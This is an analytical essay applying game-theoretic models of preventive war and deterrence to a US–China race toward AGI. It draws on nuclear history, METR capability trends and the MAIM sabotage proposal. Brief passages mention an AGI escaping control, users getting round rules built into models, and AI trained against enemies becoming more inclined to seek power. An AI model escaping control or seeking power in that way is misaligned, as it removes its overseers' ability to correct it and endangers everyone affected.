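States have repeatedly had to decide how long to watch a nuclear programme before acting. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, by Bas and Coe, models this decision over a series of periods. In each period, the two states bargain over whatever they dispute, the watching state decides whether to attack, and the programme may advance. The programme has two stages. In any period, it has a probability *ε* of completing the first stage or, if that is already complete, a probability *λ* of completing the second and producing a weapon. The watching state has a probability *σ* of receiving a signal that correctly shows the programme's stage, and otherwise learns nothing.

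Without a deal, the watching state bargains until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks, as explained earlier. It treats the weapon as imminent if a signal shows that the programme has reached the second stage, or if enough periods pass without news. (It attacks only if the weapon would shift the balance of power by more than a war would cost both sides.) Its suspicion grows during a silence. After *i* periods without a signal, the odds that the programme is in the second stage rather than the first are:

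odds = *ε* × (*α* + *α*² + … + *α*ⁱ), where *α* = (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *ε*)

Suppose the first stage is fairly easy (*ε* = 0.3) and the second is hard (*λ* = 0.1). The probability that the programme has reached the second stage is 28 per cent after one period without a weapon, 60 per cent after three and 77 per cent after five. If the second stage is easier than the first (*λ* = 0.5), the probability never rises above 43 per cent. A programme that had reached an easy second stage would probably have finished by now, so the lack of a weapon suggests that it is still in the first. With AGI, nobody knows whether the last step is the hard one, so two analysts could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about a Chinese laboratory from the same silence.

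The Soviet bomb of 1949 is a real example of the surprise weapon mentioned earlier. The watching state may also get clear evidence and strike, as Israel did in Syria, or come close to war before receiving reassuring news.

The appendix to the paper also contains a formula that shows why speed matters so much. If the watching state refuses to attack without proof, the chance that the programme succeeds first is:

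chance of surprise = *λ* / (*λ* + *σ* − *λσ*)

If the watching state has a 25 per cent chance of a clear signal in each six-month period, the chance of surprise is 31 per cent when the last stage takes five years on average (*λ* = 0.1) and 80 per cent when it takes one year (*λ* = 0.5). A state that insists on proof about a fast programme will therefore usually be too late, although acting on suspicion will start more wars by mistake.

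In the model, such a mistake is only about timing, since every programme aims at a weapon. A government watching a rival's AI programme could also be wrong about its aim, since it is unclear whether Chinese developers are racing to AGI. The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when the programme succeeds. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but a developer could keep an AI model secret.

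*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) warns that policies to delay a nuclear programme or monitor it better may encourage proliferation. A watching state that expects slow progress or good intelligence is willing to wait longer before attacking, which gives the programme more time. The watching state may still be better off, because it fights fewer wars.

A deal could spare both states the wait, but it is hard to time. In later work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one when the rival's programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A state has to offer its rival more in a late deal, and a rival that expects the better offer will refuse an early one and keep working. Beijing could reason the same way about AI if it thought Washington would offer more for restraint once China was close to AGI. Washington might get an early deal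 more easily if it could persuade Beijing that no better offer would follow.

### Hurrying one's own system into use

A worried state could deploy its own AGI before its rival does, instead of attacking. David Tan, who works on finance, models the decision to deploy first in the May 2026 version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He uses "preemption" in the economist's sense of moving before a competitor.

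In older models of research races, a risky technology could lead both competitors to hold back, because a failed investment hurt only the firm that made it. Tan assumes that an AGI which escapes control would hurt both states equally. The payoffs are:

payoff from deploying first = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

payoff from letting the rival deploy = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of a safe AGI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each state, *I* is the cost of deploying first, and *S* is the loser's share of the value. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

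gain from deploying first = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

*D* has disappeared, because the state faces the same chance of catastrophe whichever side deploys. Suppose *V* is 100, *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and the loser gets nothing:

| | Catastrophe costs each state 500 | Catastrophe costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −130 |
| Let the rival deploy | −100 | −200 |
| Gain from deploying first | 70 | 70 |

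The state expects to lose either way, but it deploys because it expects to lose more by holding back. Doubling the size of the catastrophe makes both outcomes worse but does not change the choice.

More generally, a state prefers deploying first to following once *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is 12.5 here. Deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 137.5 when *D* is 500. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Comparing the two thresholds shows that the region exists whenever:

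*D* > *S* × *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*))

(The paper prints a different condition, which still contains *V* and does not follow from its own equations.) If the loser gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so any possible catastrophe creates such a region. A larger *D* widens the region by raising the upper threshold without changing the lower one. A planner who cared about both states would wait until *V* reached 262.5.

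### How much depends on Tan's assumptions

One assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing, but giving it slightly more changes little. With the same numbers, the loser would have to receive about 44 per cent of the value before a state preferred to let its rival go first. At about 48 per cent, the suicide region disappears. Tan proposes a treaty to share the gains, but the loser would need a reason to trust the winner to honour it. The model also treats *V* as a fixed prize for two states to divide, whereas useful technologies often spread through trade and copying, so both states might gain a lot even without a treaty.

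A more fragile assumption is that waiting does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe. The payoff for holding back has the rival deploying at the same moment, with a system that is exactly as safe. Suppose instead that holding back raises the chance of a safe AGI from *π* to *π′*, because the rival isn't ready and researchers have more time. If the loser still gets nothing:

gain from deploying first = *πV* − *I* − (*π′* − *π*)*D*

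The comparison now includes the catastrophe again, so a worse catastrophe makes a state more cautious, as most people would expect. When the catastrophe means a loss of 500, the state should hold back if doing so raises the chance of safety from 80 to more than 94 per cent. When the loss is 1,000, the chance only has to rise above 87 per cent.

The same formula can also give a state more reason to hurry. Tan considers a state that thinks its rival is less careful than itself. If it believes the rival's AGI would be safe only 70 per cent of the time, its gain from deploying first rises from 70 to 120, and the gain is greater still if the catastrophe would be larger. He calls this the "saviour's trap". The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the most reason to hurry, provided that they trust themselves more than their rival. Washington and Beijing could each believe that the other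 is less careful, though at most one of them would be right.

Tan accepts that a secure lead makes waiting worthwhile. He assumes that each year of research raises the chance that a system is safe, but by less than the year before. If four years of research have brought that chance to 80 per cent, his formula gives about 87 per cent after a fifth. A state that knew its rival needed at least another year could wait that year before deploying, which would turn an expected loss of 30 into an expected gain of about 10. Good monitoring would help a state do this. But Tan expects that a state that was behind would rush out an unsafe system if monitoring showed that its rival was nearly ready.

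He also doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. After one, both states may believe that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but a higher *D* doesn't change either state's choice in his basic model. An accident might have more effect if it changed their view of *π′*, for example by showing that another year of safety work would prevent a known kind of failure.

### When a shared danger makes restraint stable

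Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result with a model for RAND. Two countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. One will reach AGI first and receive a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, *c*, from the extra danger.

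Mutual caution is stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone, when:

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.2, so the right-hand side is 24. If the shared cost is only 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual caution. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With a shared cost of 40, the payoffs to one country are:

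| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

A country that expects its rival to be cautious should now be cautious too, because caution yields 60 and acceleration yields 44. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

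The right-hand column is consistent with Tan's model. Once the rival is accelerating, a country gains 24 by doing the same, however large the shared loss is, because it suffers that loss either way. The two models differ on whether the rival would stay cautious if it expected the same in return. Tan says that his states are already racing and that each treats the other's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues describe states that can still choose. To settle this question, a government needs evidence about how the rival would respond to restraint, rather than a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be.

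Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a "trust dilemma". An American race is justified chiefly by the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the beliefs behind this justification also imply that racing would risk a great-power war and loss of control over the AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will". Root also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

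All of this depends on both countries seeing the same risks and payoffs, as Abraham and colleagues assume. If Washington thinks *c* is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing accelerates. They also stress that cooperation would need ways to check what each side was doing. Finally, they assume that one country's acceleration creates as much danger as two, which may understate the benefit of one country being cautious alone.

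In the second model, the countries invest over many rounds and earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. Suppose mutual caution earns a country 1 more per round than racing ahead alone would, perhaps because it has fewer accidents. Even with a shared loss of only 10, mutual caution is then stable if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 7 per cent. Above that, winning the race matters more than the steady returns. Restraint that depends on those returns could therefore last for years and then fail as AGI approaches. A lasting agreement would need penalties or inspections that still worked at that point.

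### Months of progress, years of diplomacy

Evidence on how fast AI is improving gives only a rough idea of *q*. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four months, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

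By then, the best model METR had tested could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers results beyond that length unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the current pace is uncertain even on this measure.

The next table uses all three rates to show how many times the length would double during some government actions described earlier.

| Government action | Time taken | Doublings at 196 days | At four months | At 89 days |
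|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the 2022 chip controls to Nvidia's redesigned chips | 12 months | 1.9 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Move from the interim to the final Iran deal | 20 months | 3.1 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Move from the first US–China meeting on AI risks to a regular dialogue | 28 months | 4.3 | 7 | 9.6 |

After five doublings, AI systems can complete tasks 32 times as long, so states could start negotiating a limit on one kind of system and finish when a very different kind is in use.

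However, a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may bring a rival much less than twice as close to a decisive advantage. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear measures of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Success on long, well-defined tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good research.

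Suppose a decisive capability needs systems that can do a working year's task, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours requires seven doublings, which would take 20 months at the fastest rate and 45 months at the slowest. Using the same METR data, one official could put the danger inside the two-year window and another could put it well outside. They would then disagree about whether the state can safely wait six months, even if they agreed about everything else.

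*q* also has to cover the state's own delays. If the state waits six months for an alarm and then takes a year to write and enforce a new rule, *q* covers 18 months. If success is equally likely in any month, three-quarters of the dangerous programmes would finish before the rule took effect. Officials can shorten the delay by drafting rules, consulting allies and agreeing inspection methods before the alarm is ready.

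The case for starting early is strongest for slow measures. A treaty that takes 20 months to negotiate is of little use if the state opens talks only after an alarm. An air strike that the armed forces have already planned could begin within days, so the state loses much less by waiting, unless the target is about to become much harder to hit.

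## When does fear of falling behind lead to attack?

War destroys things both sides value, so two states that expect one should normally be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why they may fail even if neither is mistaken about the other. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep respecting today's settlement, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong enough to demand better terms. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A state that expects to be too weak to resist its rival's demands later may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

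### How large a shift leads to war

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, of which 10 arrives this year and 90 in later years. A war would give all of it to the winner and inflict losses of 10 on each side. The state deciding whether to attack has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 40 per cent chance from next year on.

If the deciding state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10, or 60, and the rival can expect 20. Together they get 80, so the war wastes 20. Next year, the rival could expect 0.6 × 90 − 10, or 44, from fighting, and it won't settle for less. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's 10 and asks for only 44 of next year's 90, the deciding state gets 10 + 46, or 56, which is less than the 60 it can expect from attacking now.

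Let *R*₁ be what the rival could expect from fighting now, *R*₂ what it could expect from fighting later, and *W* what a war now would waste. Attacking leaves the deciding state with the total minus *W* and *R*₁, while waiting leaves it with the total minus *R*₂ at best. It therefore attacks if:

*R*₂ − *R*₁ > *W*

In the example, the rival's position improves by 24 and the war wastes 20. Small changes to the numbers make a deal possible:

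| Change to the example | Attack now | Best result from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 56 |
| The chance of winning falls only to 50 per cent | 60 | 65 |
| War costs each side 15 | 55 | 61 |
| 40 of the 100 arrives this year | 60 | 74 |

The last row shows why it matters how much the rival can concede today. The rival can break a promise about next year, but it can't take back what the deciding state has already received. The formula also assumes that the rival won't bargain as hard as it could next year. If it did, the deciding state would get 10 now and 26 later, and a smaller shift would be enough to cause a war.

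Slow shifts in power are much safer. If the deciding state's chance of winning fell by 3 percentage points a year for ten years, the rival's position would improve by less than 3 points each year, and the two states could keep adjusting the settlement. AGI is worrying because it might shift power by the same total amount within months.

The weakening country could be China, if AI speeds up AI research and the American lead grows, or the United States, if China is catching up. Both governments could also fear at the same time that they are falling behind. The model leaves out this possibility because its two states agree on the odds.

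### When the rival can hide its programme

In Powell's model, the rival grows stronger without choosing to. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a military investment that a government chooses to make. If its opponent is sure to see the investment and attack, the government has no reason to make it, and peace holds. If the government can hide the work, it may hope to reveal the weapon only once it is finished and too late to stop. Its opponent knows this and may attack because it suspects that such work is under way.

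For example, suppose that a rival loses 30 by building a secret weapon and gains 40 from it if nobody attacks. The deciding state loses 100 if the weapon is finished and 20 if it attacks, whether or not it finds anything. An attack hurts the rival equally in both cases. The rival would always build if the deciding state never attacked, and would never build if it always attacked. In the only stable result, the rival builds one time in five and the deciding state attacks one time in four, because neither can then gain by changing how often it acts. In 100 such situations, there are on average 25 attacks, of which 20 hit a state that has built nothing, and 15 weapons still get through.

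If spies caught more than a quarter of the programmes in time, and the deciding state always attacked those, building would no longer be worthwhile, so there would be no programmes to attack. Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

This differs from the earlier example, in which perfect information led the state to attack in one case out of ten, because that example held the rival's plans fixed. Debs and Monteiro let the rival give up its programme when it expects to be caught. AI falls between these two cases. A government could cancel a secret state project to avoid an attack, but it would be far more reluctant to stop the companies that produce much of the country's AI progress in pursuit of ordinary profits.

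### Making the prize smaller

The incentive to attack also depends on what the winner would get. Liu and Wen (2021) argue in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* that a rising power can sometimes keep the peace by leaving a trade barrier in place. By war they mainly mean a trade war, which they assume would end any chance of removing the barrier.

Suppose a barrier halves the value of the market in the first example. An attack now would be worth only 0.7 × 50 − 10, or 25, to the weakening state. If it waits and the rival lifts the barrier next year, it can expect at least 26, even if the rival bargains hard. Without the barrier, attacking would be worth 60 and waiting 36, so the barrier prevents the war, although it wastes half of this year's trade.

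Liu and Wen apply this to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which removed many barriers, and the American trade war that began in 2018. The sequence fits their model, although a lot else changed in those 17 years. If the United States is the rising power in AI, its chip controls could have a similar effect, because an attack would end any hope of having them lifted. But Beijing would have to believe that Washington meant to lift them once the United States was stronger. A state that bombs data centres is also trying to prevent a shift in power, so shrinking the market removes less of its motive.

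### How likely is a preventive attack over AGI?

Besides the three variables corresponding to *L*, *e* and *C* in the worked example, Burdette and Demelash consider whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to Import AI, this includes expecting the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger, as well as expecting a war.

If AGI spreads slowly through an economy and its armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up, and the shift in power is less alarming. If AI systems improve themselves quickly and the first state to have them keeps its advantage, the shift could be sudden and lasting. An attack is more likely to work if the rival's AGI depends on a few enormous data centres than if its computers are spread across many protected sites. How much leaders expect to lose by attacking depends mostly on whether they think they can do it without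 starting a general war. A government that already expects its rival to attack or blackmail it sees less to lose by fighting first.

Powell's formula has no term for how well an attack works, because it assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. Most of the earlier estimates were that bombing data centres would delay a rival's programme by months. A state that attacks and gains six months has fought a war and will soon face the same shift in power again.

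Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, may have better means of attack, and can see its advantage disappearing as others catch up. A state without AGI has more to fear, but to prevent a monopoly it would have to act on a forecast.

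One reassuring precedent is that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, although some prominent people urged it to. But the United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. If one state had a monopoly on AGI, its rival might have no comparable way to retaliate.

According to RAND, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever is first. Import AI notes that people who teach policymakers how powerful AI may become could therefore make an attack more likely. Keeping governments ignorant would also be dangerous, since they would be badly prepared for everything else AI might do.

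RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another study, suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong. It suggests that uncertainty might also deter leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

### What nuclear weapons rule out

In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon thinks AGI would shift power between states much less than people assume. A country that can destroy an invader's cities is extremely dangerous to invade, however strong the invader's economy or advanced its drones. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. AGI would change this only if it let its owner destroy all of an opponent's nuclear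 weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance of them all working would be only about 37 per cent. A real plan would include backups, but the defender could add decoys. A few surviving weapons might be enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities.

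Even if AGI made perfect missile defence possible, which Fearon doubts, a threatened state could still smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country or send them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon argues that any intelligence has limits, in reply to people who answer each of these points by imagining a still more capable AGI. Such an AGI couldn't break the laws of physics or predict an order that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't turn a brilliant weapon design into an army without factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Fearon concedes that reliable mind control would defeat his argument, but says that nuclear weapons would then be far from the only problem.

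He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AGI would therefore give its owner limited power to coerce China or the United States over anything vital.

If Fearon is right, *L* has an upper limit for states with secure nuclear forces. In the worked example, reducing *L* from 200 to 100 made attack the wrong choice at every probability. Losses within that limit could still be serious. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan, and he worries about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. His argument therefore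 offers little reassurance to an official who mainly fears that a rival will lose control of its system.

### Beliefs about AGI

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends less on how quickly AGI arrives or what it actually does than on what leaders believe about it. A president who thinks a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming first strike may attack, even if Fearon is right that such a strike won't work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar point about crises, in which even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to launch its own.

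Fearon's argument is still useful, because leaders can learn from it. But an analyst who wants to predict an attack should put the leader's estimate of *L* into the formula, while one advising the leader should try to correct that estimate.

Mueller also thinks Beijing might have no interest in attacking. Its leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the work they hoped to take. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

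### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

The American debate over China's nuclear programme shows how much such beliefs can differ even among officials who see much the same intelligence. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster. He told advisers that a nuclear test ban was worth having largely because it might hinder China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a list of possible measures, from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade, air strikes and the use of a nuclear weapon. In July Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September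 Chiang Kai-shek's son came from Taiwan to propose commando raids on the mainland's nuclear sites, but American officials doubted that they would work.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined the case for attacking China's nuclear programme in a study completed in April 1964. He considered overt air attacks and several kinds of covert action, and advised against all of them unless China had already committed major aggression. He expected China's arsenal to remain small and vulnerable compared with the American one, which would give its leaders good reason to be cautious. He thought even a successful attack would delay the programme by only perhaps four or five years, and the United States couldn't be sure that it had found every important site. An unprovoked attack would also be very damaging politically.

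In Powell's terms, Johnson thought that the shift in power was small and that war would waste a lot. Kennedy had feared a much larger shift. Johnson also rejected as inadequate a delay far longer than bombing seems likely to achieve against a modern AI programme.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider if war with China began for some other reason, and they were willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who treated a Chinese bomb as something the world would have to accept. China carried out its first test on 16 October.

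China's first nuclear test showed that American intelligence had been wrong. Analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium and had thought in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium, so a strike aimed mainly at plutonium production would have missed the material it depended on.

Some officials still thought Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger. George Rathjens, of the government's arms-control agency, argued in December 1964 that an attack deserved more serious thought, partly because China's example would lead other countries to want the bomb. India did test a nuclear device in 1974, partly because it feared China. But American relations with China improved, and the president visited Beijing in 1972.

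The American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear programme was easier than a future decision about AGI might be. The United States was far stronger than China, the president was facing an election and a growing war in Vietnam, and Washington knew roughly what a nuclear bomb could do. A Chinese government afraid of American AGI today would be the weaker party. But if it accepted Fearon's argument, it could make its own nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would be much less risky than attacking American data centres.

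### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller describes three kinds of measures a state can take to avoid being attacked. It can protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the rival.

Protection includes concealment, stronger buildings, active defences and spare capacity. The state pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can still look for the weakest point. Mueller also counts as protection an attack on the other side's offensive forces before it can use them, but this could start the war that the state was trying to avoid.

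Retaliation may be cheaper, since both countries already have armed forces capable of it. Threatening war over a large missile attack is believable, but threatening it over a small act of sabotage is much less so, and either threat does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

Positive incentives matter because a state compares attacking with what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position without war was intolerable. Washington could offer joint research, more openness about its intentions or a share in the technology. These offers need to bring continuing benefits that would stop if the rival attacked. They also take time to work, because foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their existing suspicions.

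The three approaches can conflict. A state that makes its data centres invulnerable can't also reassure a rival by leaving them exposed, and shared technology may help the rival attack. Spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks cause fewer of these conflicts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends combining restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

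### Would anyone believe a promise of restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AGI to destroy them, which is the commitment problem from the rising state's side. Its answer depends on how certain those countries already are of the danger.

Suppose an adversary is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and may want to use it for conquest. Breaking a promise of restraint would bring an aggressive American government a gain *V* and a penalty *m*. The promise is believable only if:

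*m* ≥ *V*

If an aggressive government values conquest at 500 and the reputation it would lose by breaking a promise at 50, it would promise not to conquer its rival, wait until it was strong, and then break the promise. Spending money in advance doesn't prove good intentions either, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and would spend the money just as readily. American intentions may also change with the president, as they did in 2018 when the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

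The paper suggests several stronger measures:

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules inside AI systems | Models refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can often get round such rules, and outsiders can't easily check them |
| More power for Congress | The president must consult it before using force | Voters may not punish a successful attack |
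| Escrow | A third country holds American chips and can seize or destroy them if the United States breaks its promise | A very powerful state might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons work only after an enemy attacks | The state could build other weapons or deceive the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | Important systems lock or break if their owner strikes first | A false alarm could disable them |

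Escrow would work best with chips because the United States could keep using them remotely while they stayed abroad. Automatic punishment has a partial precedent in the Iran deal, which restored United Nations sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025. According to the paper, Washington is very unlikely to agree to the last three measures today, and it is unclear whether it should. Some milder steps could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret AI weapons might persuade China that such weapons were close.

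An attack is easier to prevent if the adversary has doubts. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that, if it is, the United States would get it, and a 70 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy China's government. Together these give a 21 per cent chance of disaster. If the disaster would be five times as bad for China as a preventive war, war looks better when the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. Reducing Beijing's 70 per cent estimate to 50 per cent lowers that chance to 15 per cent, and Beijing no longer has a reason to attack. American promises would not have to be fully convincing to achieve that. They might not have to last for ever either, since Beijing may expect to catch up.

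The paper treats this kind of uncertainty as the likely case and concludes that restraint could then be useful, though it doesn't claim that restraint is the best option. The benefit is also fragile. If evidence emerged that a decisive advantage was certainly possible, the 15 per cent above would become 30, and the same promises would no longer be enough.

China would face similar doubts about its own promises. On the day of its first nuclear test, it pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. For decades it kept a small force and apparently stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which made the pledge easier to believe. Its recent nuclear build-up has made some American officials more sceptical. An equivalent pledge about AGI would have less physical evidence behind it, because outsiders can't see what a model's owner has told it to do.

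A promise not to destroy other states also does not cover the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely. A government with AGI could bomb or sabotage a follower's data centres to keep its monopoly without threatening the follower's survival, and so without breaking the promise. To reassure the follower, the government would have to promise to let it catch up, which is a much larger concession.

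## Does a threat of sabotage deter a rival?

A state that can't rely on its rival's promises can threaten sabotage instead. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for mutual threats of sabotage, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They named it after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have destroyed it in return.

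The argument that a threat of sabotage deters a rival has three premises. The first is that a bid for AI dominance threatens other states' survival. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way round nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger too. The second premise is that rivals can see the bid coming. They would look mainly for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. The third is that rivals can disable the project and would accept the consequences of doing so, because developers have weak security and depend on huge data centres and fragile chip supply chains. On this argument, each state expects its own bid to fail and therefore holds back.

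In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage. They argue that a developer would need so much time and effort to guard against every kind of sabotage that it would fall behind its competitors. They also want states to agree on an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open attacks, so that a rival has several chances to stop.

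### A prediction and a proposal

MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave like this and a proposal that they should. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the original paper blurred the two. A defender of the paper separated them in a comment on the article. The commenter argued that states can already spy on and cripple each other's large AI projects and have reasons to do so, and that states should keep those projects vulnerable even if later ones need less centralised computing. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by supporters of MAIM, goes further and urges Washington to make clear that destabilising projects abroad will provoke retaliation.

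Delaney later put numbers on the prediction for IAPS, with China threatening the United States. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but by his own definitions that chance is 42 per cent, because the second step already includes the delay. His steps also leave out the case where the threat deters the United States without an attack.

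Even if states are likely to threaten sabotage, it may be bad for them to do so. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but states in a standoff would also want AI systems trained to work against their enemies, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power. It doesn't find that either effect clearly outweighs the other.

### When a threat is enough

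A rival holds back if it expects to lose more by going on than it would gain:

*s* × *F* + *R* > *G*

Here *G* is what the rival would gain if nobody interfered, *s* is the chance that sabotage stops its programme, *F* is what it loses if that happens, and *R* is the retaliation it expects on top. *F* has two parts, because a rival whose programme fails misses the gain *G* and also wastes *K*, the money and effort it has put in. The condition is therefore:

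*s* × (*G* + *K*) + *R* > *G*

Suppose *G* is 100 and *K* is 40. The threatening state has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the bid in time and acting on it, and if it acts, an 80 per cent chance of stopping the programme, so *s* is 0.72. Whenever it acts, it also causes other damage worth 20, so *R* is 18. The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | State notices and acts | Attack stops the programme | Expected loss from going on | Gain | Rival's choice |
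|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 80% | 118.8 | 100 | Hold back |
| Poor visibility | 50% | 80% | 66 | 100 | Go on |
| Hardened facilities | 90% | 50% | 81 | 100 | Go on |
| Hardened facilities, other damage raised to 60 | 90% | 50% | 117 | 100 | Hold back |
| Much larger prize | 90% | 80% | 334.8 | 400 | Go on |

In the starting example, the threat of sabotage only just deters the rival, even though the sabotage would succeed nearly three times in four. Without the retaliation, the threat would still deter the rival, but by a margin of less than one point. Either better concealment or stronger buildings would be enough to make the threat fail.

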